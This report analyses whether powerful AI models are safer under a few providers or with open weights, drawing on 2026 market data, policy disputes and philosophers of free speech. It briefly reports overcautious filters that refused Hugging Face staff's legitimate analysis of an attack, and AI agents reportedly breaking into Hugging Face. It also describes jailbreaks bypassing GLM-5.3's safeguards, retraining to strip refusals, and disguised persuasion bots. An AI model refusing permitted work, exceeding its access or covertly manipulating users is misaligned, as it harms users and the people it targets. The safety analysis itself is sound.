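# Concentrated control or open access: which is the safer way to manage powerful AI as a medium of mass communication

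## What concentrated control and open access mean for AI

Under concentrated control, a few companies decide who may use the most powerful AI models and what those models will say. Under open access, anyone with suitable computers may run and modify powerful models. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about which arrangement is safer. Much of their argument concerns cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the outcome will also determine who controls a medium through which many people now get explanations, advice and some of their news. For a medium of communication, safety means protection from deception, incitement and manipulation, whoever is behind them. People had similar disputes over the printing press and radio.

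In this report, AI means large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from a very large amount of text and write new text in reply to requests. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT is a language model that people use through a chat window. A provider is a company that runs a model on its own computers and lets others use it through an app or a paid connection.

### A mass medium with private answers

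OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Both counts come from OpenAI and include use for homework and programming as well as for questions about politics. Still, by these counts, one company reaches more people than any newspaper ever did.

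A chatbot is a mass medium because millions of people put questions to the same model, and a change to that model alters the answers all of them get. Newspapers and broadcasters send the same content to their whole audience, whereas a chatbot writes a new text for each person. A reader who doubts an answer can object and get a response. The chatbot also adapts to the reader's language, knowledge and apparent opinions, which helps it clear up a particular misunderstanding but would help it equally well to find the argument most likely to persuade that reader.

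There is no public copy of what a chatbot tells a particular person, though the provider may have a log. With a newspaper, anyone can find yesterday's issue in an archive and show that it printed a falsehood, and rival papers have every reason to do so. To check a chatbot, outsiders have to ask it their own questions and infer from a sample what everyone else is getting. This is hard because the same question can produce different wording each time.

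### Where a provider can decide what is said

A provider that builds its own model can shape the model's answers at seven points or more, which roughly follow the order in which a model is made and sold.

The developer first chooses which text to include in the training data and which to throw out. A subject that hardly appears in the data will get little coverage in the model's answers. Training on this text produces the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the finished model. There can be trillions of them.

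After this stage, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further. People or other models compare possible replies, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better-rated kind more likely. Through this training, the model learns what to refuse, whether to offer an opinion on abortion, and how much space to give each party in a border dispute. Whoever writes the rating instructions has considerable influence over these behaviours.

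The system prompt, which comes next, is a set of standing instructions that the provider places ahead of every conversation and that the user does not normally see. The provider might use it to tell the model to be brief or to avoid naming a candidate. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, but a provider can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, and the change applies to all users at once.

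Filters are separate programs that inspect requests or replies and block some of them. Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models, uses them to screen queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a magazine report. Filters also block legitimate users. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. When Hugging Face's staff asked leading hosted models to help analyse the attack, the filters misclassified the questions as hacking and the models refused. The staff turned to a Chinese model that they could run without those filters.

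When a chatbot searches the web, the provider also chooses which search index to use and which sites to exclude. An excluded newspaper won't appear in the answer, however good its reporting. The provider sets the account rules, which determine who can use the chatbot, at what price and from which countries, and it can ban people who break its terms. It can also retire a model or replace it with a new version, and users who preferred the old one have no copy to go back to.

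All seven apply to a hosted model, which people can use only through its provider. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. (Companies and journalists often call this "open source". People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that in AI the phrase mostly refers to open weights.) Publishing the weights removes some of the developer's controls and leaves others partly in place.

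| Point of control | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Training data | The effects stay in the model |
| Later training | The effects stay until someone retrains the model |
| System prompt | Whoever runs the copy writes it |
| Filters | None, unless whoever runs the copy adds some |
| Search sources | Whoever runs the copy chooses them |
| Account rules | None for people running their own copy |
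| Withdrawal | Impossible for copies already downloaded |

Later training is a doubtful way to control an open-weight model. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, and the refusals travel with the files, but users can soon get around them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it potentially harder to trick with clever prompts than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) added that this hardly matters to someone running a private copy, who can bypass the safeguards regardless. One way is to retrain the model. Researchers have found it surprisingly easy to make a safe open model comply with harmful requests, according to the Newsroom America summary, and a recent preprint found no tamper-proofing method that withstands every attack.

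Publishing a model's weights gives control only to those who can run the model, and few people can run the largest ones. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). At one byte per parameter, that is 2.8 terabytes, far beyond the memory of a home computer. Even Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled the model, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Smaller open models do run on a laptop, but people who want one of the best will mostly use it through a company's service, and that company writes the system prompt and sets the filters. With open weights, there can be many such companies with different policies,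 and a dissatisfied user with enough money can start another.

### Building, using and deciding

Arguments about "access" to AI tend to mix three separate questions: who may build strong models, who may use them, and who decides what they output.

ChatGPT combines wide use with concentrated control. Almost anyone with an internet connection can use it, but OpenAI alone trains the model, writes its standing instructions and decides when to retire it. When a company cites its billion users as proof that it has democratised AI, it shows that many people can use the product but leaves open who controls its content.

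Building models can also be concentrated while control over what they say is dispersed. Very few organisations could have built Kimi K3, but once Moonshot had published the weights, any firm with the hardware could decide what its own copy would say about Moonshot or the Chinese government. A law restricting who may train strong models would therefore affect public speech quite differently from a law forbidding the publication of their weights, even if both had the same title and justification.

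### Harm by users and harm by controllers

Two kinds of danger are at stake, and each side in the dispute tends to start from a different one.

Users can do harm with a model. A fraudster can use it to write thousands of convincing letters, and a political operative can use it to invent eyewitnesses to a massacre that never happened. The victims are usually third parties, and each deception requires someone's deliberate effort.

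Those who control a model can use it to harm its users. A provider, an owner or a government with power over the provider can distort the model's answers by adding falsehoods or, less noticeably, by leaving things out. A single decision can affect every user, and because each sees only their own answers, users may have little chance to compare them.

Choosing between the two arrangements is hard because the same controls can block harmful speech or censor legitimate speech. A filter that stops a user from producing incitement can also stop a user from producing criticism of a minister if the list of forbidden subjects is changed. Removing the filter prevents both uses. People who worry mainly about users will therefore see the seven points of control as safeguards, while those who worry mainly about controllers will see them as the danger.

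The division is not always clear. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model, retrains it to favour one party and offers it to the public as a neutral assistant is both a user of the model and a controller of the medium. The original developer also keeps some influence after publication, because the published weights include any slant introduced in training. Others can retrain the model to remove that slant, but only if they notice it. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), an article in favour of open weights, concedes that the dominance of Chinese models among open-weight models raises "potential questions around censorship and control".

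In 2026 the public argument was mostly about users, particularly hackers. In late September Anthropic argued in a report that GLM-5.3, a newer Z.ai model, posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours more caution. Both have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that run everybody's models and Anthropic sells access to hosted ones. Neither argument is chiefly about news or elections. But if governments restricted open weights because of hacking, the restriction would also apply to the models people use to ask about elections, and fewer parties would decide how those questions are answered.

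### The market at the end of 2026

The strongest models are available only from their providers. According to the Newsroom America summary, the top eight models in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking in October 2026 were all closed, with open models a few months behind. The gap varies. In July, Xinhua reported that Kimi K3 ranked third on the firm's tests, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

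The best open-weight models are Chinese. The top three in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), from April, came from Moonshot, the phone maker Xiaomi and the start-up DeepSeek. CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Kimi K3 followed, and in November Moonshot released the weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily described as the largest open model in the world. Xinhua and People's Daily are Chinese state media with an interest in promoting a national success, but the American sources agree that Chinese open-weight models lead.

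Three providers are often reported to account for about 88 percent of US enterprises' use of AI models through APIs, the paid connections that let a company's software call a model. The World Economic Forum article repeated this figure in September 2026 as a reason to support open weights. Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote the article, works for Reflection, an open-weight company that had signed an open letter on the subject that summer. He took the figure from a report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) estimated the shares at 40 percent for Anthropic, 27 for OpenAI and 21 for Google. Tully, Redfern and colleagues surveyed about 500 US decision-makers, asked what share of their AI work went to each model, weighted the replies by the size of the business and checked the result against published accounts.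 The 88 percent is therefore an estimate of spending based on what managers remember.

Menlo, which produced the figure, also has an interest in it. It has invested in Anthropic over several funding rounds (TechBriefly, 2025) and gains when Anthropic looks dominant. The person who passed the figure on works for a company that gains when dominance looks alarming, so neither had much reason to look for a smaller one.

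It is also out of date. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), published in November, puts Anthropic at 55 percent of enterprise API spending, OpenAI at 31 and Google at 9, for a total of 95 percent. The firm estimates that the same three had 69 percent in 2023. Their order has changed a great deal, with OpenAI falling from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 in 2025, so the market has grown more concentrated but no company's position in it is secure.

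A different survey gives a lower total for the same three firms. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported on 162 companies that had named their main platform for building AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps. A third chose OpenAI, 24 percent Google and 11 percent Anthropic, about two thirds in total, and the firms rank in a different order. The two surveys do not contradict each other, because one measures platform choice and the other spending, but together they make it look much more certain which firms lead than what their exact shares are.

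Spending also understates how much text open models produce. In Menlo's 2026 figures, they accounted for 4 percent of spending but 19 percent of usage. The Chinese business journalist 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, reports average prices of $0.13 per million tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure text) for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19 percent of usage would account for about 4 percent of spending. Chinese models received 89 percent of US enterprises' spending on open models, including 61 percent for Kimi alone, while Llama, from the American company Meta, received 7 percent.

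None of these business figures measures whose answers the public reads. Programming is the largest use that companies pay for. By Menlo Ventures' count, autonomous agents account for 80 percent of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users are probably the better guide to concentration in the medium that citizens consult, though that figure doesn't show how many of those people also use a rival.

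## The case for keeping powerful AI with a few providers

People who want the strongest models to stay with their providers usually start from what a user could do with one. Some of them don't much trust the providers either, but they think a company that answers requests one at a time is less dangerous than a file that anyone can download and alter. Their argument has four premises:

1. Strong models let many people do serious harm.
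2. A provider can screen requests, trace abuse and close accounts.
3. A government can regulate a few firms, and hold them liable, more easily than it can police millions of users.
4. Nobody can recall published weights, so caution should come first.

### What would have to be true

A model can have an alarming ability without adding much danger. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model that worried Anthropic, to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who merely opened it. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that after finding the flaw, an attacker still has to plant the page and get people to visit it. The premise about harm is therefore a claim about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. It holds if would-be attackers were held back by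 a lack of skill and the model supplies that skill. If they also lacked money, accomplices or a motive, the model helps them less.

Screening works only if the provider recognises harmful requests and its filters withstand attempts to get round them. According to The Decoder, AI labs know from their usage data that people already attempt cyber and biological misuse with closed models.

Screening also achieves little if the same people can find an equally good model without filters. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and estimated that its hacking ability was four to seven months behind that of the best closed models. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. On these figures, filters on the best closed models delay attackers by several months but don't stop them permanently.

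Regulators would rather oversee a few large firms than a large number of users. Inspectors can visit three companies, demand their logs and fine them, as they do with banks, but they can't visit everyone who has a copy of a model. This only helps if the law applies to the firms. An American law covers Anthropic and OpenAI but not Z.ai in China. The regulator also has to know enough to judge the firms' work without their help, and the law has to define what they are liable for.

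Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn", as quoted in eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*. A developer that withholds its weights, however, can still release them later.

Waiting has a price, though, and a rough inequality gives the conditions under which it is worth paying. Let H be the harm if a dangerous model gets out and p the chance that this particular model is dangerous. Let s be the chance that waiting would prevent the harm, which requires both that tests reveal the danger and that nobody else publishes an equivalent model in the meantime. If the public loses a benefit B for each month of delay, a delay of T months is worthwhile when

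p × s × H > B × T

People who put caution first usually believe H is so large that even a small p and a small s are enough to justify caution. When the harm is more ordinary, s matters a great deal, and s shrinks as rival open models catch up.

The four premises support an argument against publishing model weights, but they don't limit the number of providers. Fifty companies could each host a model, screen requests and close accounts, and the only reason to prefer three is that regulators would find it more convenient. Control is concentrated mainly because so few companies can afford to build the strongest models.

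### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its most general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which covers all technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out not to be one, because they need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which very few organisations can make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and an electric current.

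Bostrom's argument depends on what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which is roughly how the world is now. States have a limited capacity to stop individuals before they act, no authority can reliably settle problems between states, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people would use a weapon of mass destruction even if it meant their own deaths. If one person in a million would do so, there would be about eight thousand of them in the world. Once such a weapon is easy to make, punishing them afterwards is useless, and Bostrom concludes that safety would require "greatly amplified capacities for preventive policing and global governance".

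Bostrom leaves open whether there is a technology that would by default destroy the civilisation that invents it, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that there isn't. He also recognises that surveillance strong enough to stop people using such a technology for mass destruction could help a despot. Screening requests to an AI model looks mild by comparison, because a provider can check them at a single point and the police don't have to watch everyone who owns a computer.

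Bostrom's conclusion, however, applies only to events at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. An engineered pandemic, Amodei's main example, might be that bad. Writing for Anthropic in July 2026, he worried that capable models might soon help people turn viruses into weapons, while a defence would take years to organise even in the best case. An ordinary wave of hacking would fall far short of Bostrom's threshold, and propaganda would probably have to start a major war to reach it.

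### Harari on information and truth

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari rejects the expectation that truth will win if everyone can publish and read freely, which he calls the naive view of information. He writes that "information has no essential link to truth" and argues that its main function is to connect people. A holy book or a national myth can hold millions together whether or not it is accurate. Fiction also has advantages in open competition, because an author can make it as simple and flattering as the audience likes, while the truth is often complicated and sometimes painful. One of Harari's examples is the role of early printing in the European witch-hunts.

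If Harari is right, opening a medium to everyone won't by itself make the public better informed, and somebody has to sort the true from the false. John Reith, the BBC's first director-general, defended its monopoly of British broadcasting partly by arguing that a single controller could keep up standards.

Harari, however, puts his trust in institutions with what he calls self-correcting mechanisms, and does not conclude that a few companies should do the sorting. Scientific journals, for instance, print refutations of their own articles, and scientists can make their names by writing these refutations. He is just as worried about networks in which all information passes through one centre, since people there have little chance of exposing the centre's mistakes. AI providers are gatekeepers with only a weak form of self-correction, because their rivals seldom see the answers people get.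 Although Harari's argument is a good reason to doubt that a medium can do without gatekeepers, it does little to show that AI companies are the right ones.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for in 2026

In 2026 the two largest sellers of hosted models based their case for restricted access mostly on the risk of hacking. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. The company gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In late September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model with similar strengths had become available without meaningful safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to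 100 percent of the time but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, though they accepted that it could also help defenders.

Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, so the second result warrants some caution. The judgement about GLM-5.3's ability has outside support, since the US government's CAISI had called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model twelve days earlier.

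OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models in *The Defender's Window* on 17 August, before Z.ai published the weights. He wrote that they were only a few months behind the best closed models at hacking and that the next release seemed "likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He linked to the launch page of GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But only a few lines of the post are about open models, and most of it is advice to companies, such as giving their security staff an AI agent and letting it look for weaknesses. When Brockman had ChatGPT examine his personal website, it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and then spent an hour fixing them. He asked AI labs, security firms and software maintainers to share their findings and fixes, but did not ask for limits on open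 models.

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) lists three requests that Anthropic made to governments in a statement Amodei published in late July: keep advanced chips out of authoritarian hands, stop industrial-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei doubted that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted "rigorous pre-release testing" to settle the question. He also said he had never advocated a ban on open weights.

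Neither company argues for a monopoly. In a plan for cybersecurity, OpenAI rejected both unrestricted release and confining the strongest hacking abilities to a few selected organisations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that it was not a good strategy "to keep powerful models to a chosen few", as Benzinga's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says Astra AI Will Be ‘Generally Available’* (2026) reported. That month, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access for approved defenders. A great many people may use the models under this scheme, but OpenAI decides whom to approve.

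Both companies also have a commercial interest, since a free model nearly as good as theirs threatens their sales of hosted access. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both were warning Washington policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, replied that the resulting rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. By 27 July, OpenAI had signed a letter with Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and dozens of others urging Washington not to restrict open weights, but Anthropic had not. Amodei denied that Anthropic was protecting its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

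A commercial motive is a good reason to examine how the proposed rules would work, though it doesn't make the warning false. A safety test applied to both open and closed models could favor the closed ones. If passing required safeguards that hold up against determined misuse, a hosted provider could pass by adding a filter. The developer of an open-weight model would have to build the safeguards into the weights, and no known method of doing that is tamper-proof. The rule could therefore add to Anthropic's expenses but effectively ban Z.ai's open-weight models, regardless of intent.

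The evidence on hacking is still hard to interpret. In July, American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3 on the 41 tasks of a test called ExploitBench and found that it could not run code of the attacker's choosing, the most severe outcome, on any of them. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54 percent on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, against 32 percent for Kimi K3. Still, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, saw little public evidence that much had changed.

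A wave of announcements of critical software flaws, known as "Black October", then strained the people who respond to security emergencies. By the end of the month Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He expected an expensive overhaul of the world's software, but not the collapse of public infrastructure. The wave is weak evidence for either side. Defenders often announce a flaw because they have found it and want users to install the fix, so a rise in announcements can mean more attacks, better defence or both.

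### From break-ins to propaganda

Restrictions that governments adopt because of hacking would also apply to political speech, but the argument for keeping powerful AI with a few providers is somewhat weaker when the harm is propaganda.

A strong model probably adds less risk in propaganda than in hacking. A false story does damage only if people see it and believe it, and other people can answer it, whereas a hacker can copy files whatever the victim believes, and no argument can undo the theft. Lack of skill also wasn't usually what stopped people from lying. Anyone can write that a candidate took bribes, but getting a large audience to read and believe the story has always been harder. The exceptions are lies that do their harm before anyone refutes them, such as a rumour that sends a crowd to burn down a mosque, or a false report on election day that the polling stations have closed.

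The argument is weakest on screening. Filters for hacking already make serious mistakes, as Hugging Face found, even though nearly everyone agrees that breaking into a hospital's computers is wrong. Propaganda is harder to screen because people don't agree on what is wrong with, say, a pamphlet against immigration. Most propaganda is lawful, and a text may be deceptive only because of how somebody uses it. Suppose a user asks for a letter from a tired nurse about conditions on her ward. The user could be a novelist, a real nurse who finds writing difficult, or a campaign that plans to circulate the letter as genuine testimony. All three could send the same request. A filter that stopped the campaign would also stop the nurse, unless the provider chose which opinions about hospitals it would help people express.

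Tracing abuse carries over better because it depends on users' conduct. If one account orders 40,000 versions of the nurse's letter, each with a different name and town, the provider can see that something is wrong and close the account without taking a view on hospitals.

Governments, good or bad, can regulate a few firms as easily on speech as on other subjects. Holding those firms liable for speech is harder, because a court needs a wrong that the law defines. Fraud, defamation and direct incitement to violence qualify in most countries, but a misleading political argument usually doesn't.

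Nobody can recall released weights from propagandists, just as nobody can recall them from hackers. But much of the case for caution depended on H being large in the inequality above, and H is usually smaller for propaganda, partly because people can repair some of the harm afterwards. The loss from waiting, B × T, now includes the lawful speech that people could have produced with the model in the meantime. English governments once made printers get permission before publishing, and many people would object to a safety test for pamphlets even if they would accept one for explosives.

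Defenders of concentrated control can reply that these comparisons are based on human liars, who tire and must be paid. Models are cheap enough to make the problem much larger. At the average price of $0.13 per million tokens that 岳 reported for open models, a hundred thousand different 300-word letters would cost a little over $5. At the average price for closed models, they would cost about $28, so money is hardly an obstacle in either case. The difference is that a hosted provider could notice the order and refuse it. Fact-checkers could never answer every letter, though they could answer a claim the letters shared.

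Defenders of concentrated control have a stronger argument when it comes to impersonation, where the lie is about who is speaking. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so a hundred thousand invented citizens mislead them even if every sentence those citizens write is defensible. In *Nexus*, Harari takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that governments outlaw fake humans as firmly as they outlaw fake money. Such a law would give providers a rule they could enforce without judging anyone's politics. Governments could also enforce it on the social networks where the fake people appear, so it would not necessarily require keeping model weights secret.

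Public rebuttal works least well against automated persuasion. Harari observes that when a person argues politics with a bot in disguise, the bot can't be persuaded, and everything the person reveals helps it find a better argument. Rebutting a false story also requires that someone other than its target has seen it, and no outsider sees what a bot tells one voter in private. If the bot runs on a hosted model, the provider may have a log that it can give to investigators, but if it runs on a downloaded copy, the only log may belong to whoever set it up.

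## The case for open access

Supporters of open access usually start from what a controller could do to everyone else. Most accept that people will misuse open models, but they expect a society to cope better with many separate abuses, which other people can see and answer, than with a single abuse by whoever controls the answers everybody reads. Their four main arguments are about power over belief, the correction of errors, privacy and competition. Each has its own premises, so a reader can reject one and keep the others.

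### Power over belief

In 2023 a group of researchers, many of them connected with OpenAI or Google, proposed that governments set safety standards for the most capable models and possibly license the companies that build them. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, thought this would give a few companies the full models and everyone else a restricted service. Howard (2023) warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that anyone with a secret model that "mediates all consumption and production of information" could "shape what people believe" and censor whatever they pleased.

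This can happen only if people get much of their information through the model, its controller can change the answers, and users have trouble noticing the change or switching to an alternative. Providers can clearly change answers. It is less clear that people depend so heavily on AI models, since ChatGPT's users also watch television and talk to their neighbours, and Howard's "all" refers to a future that may not arrive. Open access would give outsiders a copy to test and give users an alternative.

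In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Jay Stanley (2025), a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, borrows a distinction from George Orwell, who thought that tanks favour despots because they are expensive and hard to make, while muskets favour ordinary people. Stanley writes that language models looked like tanks in 2022 but might yet turn out more like muskets. If they don't, their owners will decide which biases to correct and which to leave alone, and users may find the result very hard to detect. Owners could also deny people access, as credit card companies have done to journalists whom officials disliked. Stanley adds that big companies have historically accommodated authoritarian governments, so part of the worry is that governments could capture the companies that own the models.

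Stanley also gives a reason to doubt that everything depends on who owns the technology. Broadcast television suits despots, but independent control, free speech rights and protection for competition can remove much of the danger. A supporter of open access therefore has to show that these safeguards are less dependable than a model nobody can take away.

A policy Anthropic adopted in 2026 suggests why someone might favor open access. It could silently degrade some answers when users appeared to be training competing AI systems, and Anthropic reversed it after researchers complained. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objected less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make. He takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously and calls many of the people running the leading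 labs thoughtful, but writes that "good intentions are not a governance system." The policy concerned commercial rivalry rather than politics, but a provider could use the same method on people asking about a strike or an election, who would be less likely to notice than AI researchers.

Opponents of open weights point out that nobody can recall a published model. Howard replies that a law that concentrates power may also be impossible to undo, because those who gain power will defend it. Secrecy might also keep models from the law-abiding public but not from spies or criminals, since a model is a file they can get through bribery, blackmail or theft.

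Parts of Howard's argument are out of date. He said that training a leading model cost about $100 million, which any large company could afford, and concluded that attempts at control were pointless. Konwinski says the full cost of a new version is in the billions. At that price fewer outsiders can build their own, so control looks less futile, but concentration looks like a bigger problem. Howard also thought there was plenty of time to learn before legislating, and cited an estimate that transformative general AI had less than a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2043. Few people in the field would now accept an estimate that low.

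He would rather regulate how people use models than who may develop them. Those who cause harm would be liable, and anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. This works better for a hospital, which is easy to find and has staff to handle legal requirements, than for anonymous propaganda, where it is hard to find anyone to sue.

### Milton and Mill on error

The argument about error dates back at least to 1644, when the poet John Milton published *Areopagitica* to persuade Parliament to reconsider a 1643 law that required printers to have a licence for what they published. Solomon, in *History Speaks*, describes it as the classic argument that truth emerges from open competition between ideas. Milton imagines Truth and Falsehood wrestling and asks "who ever knew Truth put to the worse in a free and open encounter?" More practically, he argues that the job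 of censor obliges even an unusually sensible person to pass only "what is vulgarly received already", meaning what most people already believe.

Milton wanted less freedom than these lines suggest. Cambridge University Library calls the liberties he argued for "partial and restricted", and he would not have extended them to Catholics. FIRE, an American free speech organisation, points out that by 1649 his government work included censoring books before publication. His inconsistency doesn't refute the argument, but Harari's point about flattering fictions is a serious challenge to it. If people prefer a simple falsehood to a complicated truth, the truth may well lose in open debate.

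John Stuart Mill made a more careful case in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He thought it sentimental to believe that truth has an inherent power to survive persecution, and noticed that people are often as zealous for error as for truth. He argued from what everyone else loses when somebody silences an opinion, and worked through three possibilities.

Mill argues that a suppressed opinion may be true, and that others then lose the chance to correct a mistake. The people who suppress it can feel sure it is false only by assuming they are infallible. Mill accepts that governments have to act on their best judgement even though they might be wrong, but says they are entitled to confidence in an opinion only if others have been free to attack it and have failed. Suppose a provider trains its model to dismiss reports of a medicine's side effect. The provider may be protecting patients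 from a rumour or hiding the first signs of a real danger, and it has made it harder to find out which.

Mill thinks silencing an opinion does harm even if the opinion is false, because people who never hear their beliefs challenged forget the reasons for them, and eventually much of their meaning. They lose "the clearer perception and livelier impression of truth, produced by its collision with error". He adds that they should hear objections from people who actually hold them. A chatbot usually presents both sides itself in the same even tone, which is convenient but doesn't quite meet that standard. Under open access, people who hold the opposing view could adapt a model to put their case as they would put it themselves.

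Mill argued that opposing opinions usually each contain part of the truth. An unpopular opinion may be wrong overall and still include a truth that the accepted one leaves out. A model that gives everyone the same carefully balanced summary could omit that truth.

Milton and Mill defended people who wanted to publish, and a chatbot that refuses to write a pamphlet doesn't stop anyone from writing it themselves. The comparison with AI works better for readers. If most people learn about objections from a handful of models, an objection that all of them omit may be almost as hard to find as a banned book. Fixing this requires models that really differ and people who compare them.

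The argument also doesn't require anyone to tolerate incitement. In his next chapter, Mill says that a newspaper should be free to claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law may punish someone for saying so to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house.

### What outsiders can learn from published weights

Konwinski applies the argument to AI: "Safety is error correction." He points to medicine and aviation, which improved because people could challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. But while an engineer can open an aircraft engine and see which part has cracked, published weights are just numbers, with no labels to show which ones encode, for example, a model's opinion of the central bank.

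A model's weights don't show which texts it learned from. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of its training data required under the definition from the Open Source Initiative, the body that defines open-source software. Developers can disclose more, as a public consortium in Switzerland did when it released its model's weights, data and training code together. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026), which favours adopting open models, concedes that access alone doesn't give people knowledge of a model or the ability to steer it.

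Open weights allow better testing. A researcher can download a model, ask it five thousand political questions, and repeat the test a year later on exactly the same model. The developer can't close her account, change the system prompt halfway through, or recognise the test and treat it differently. If a hosted model's answers change after a month, the cause might be the model, the prompt, the filters or the search index. With the weights, the researcher can also retrain one copy and compare it with the original, or examine the model's internal activity as it answers.

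She can therefore measure how far a model leans without learning why. She will still miss a slant on any subject she doesn't think to test. She also can't infer much from a good result about the same developer's chatbot, which may have its own instructions and filters. This is a serious limitation, because the chatbot is what most people use.

### Private use by dissidents and journalists

In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy in November 2026, Alex Gladstein, chief strategy officer of the Human Rights Foundation, makes the case for private use. He imagines a dissident, perhaps in Iran or Thailand, who needs an AI model's help to plan a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the provider can read her requests, a government can demand them, and a spy or disloyal employee can steal them. If she runs an open-weight model on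 her own laptop, no provider has her requests to hand over. Journalists have the same reason to keep unpublished reporting off other people's computers. Hosted services also tend to require a credit card, which excludes many people under authoritarian governments.

Gladstein has spent two years helping activists use AI. He describes how activists built online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet is down, all by telling AI agents what they wanted. This is good evidence that activists find AI useful, though he gives no figures and no case in which a local model kept someone out of prison. He also admits that local AI is at an early stage and that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the agents activists need.

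Few people can run a strong model at home, but it is getting easier. HRF points to Qwen 3.8 27B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It needs about a hundredth as much memory as Kimi K3, so it can run on an expensive laptop. Meta's Muse Glimmer can power a private agent on a Mac or PC, according to another HRF newsletter.

People can also use a larger open model on somebody else's computer without letting the computer's owner read the conversation. A secure enclave, which is a sealed part of the hardware, processes the encrypted data, though the user still has to trust whoever built the enclave. HRF notes that such services work only with open models, so published weights can help people who will never run a model themselves.

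Running a model locally protects people from the provider and anyone who can pressure the provider, but not from spyware on the laptop or police seizing it. A government can block download sites, but it can't easily disable the copies people already have. HRF reported that Russian officials have proposed laws that could block services such as ChatGPT unless the companies run them on state-controlled infrastructure. People can use a model on a laptop without sending anything abroad.

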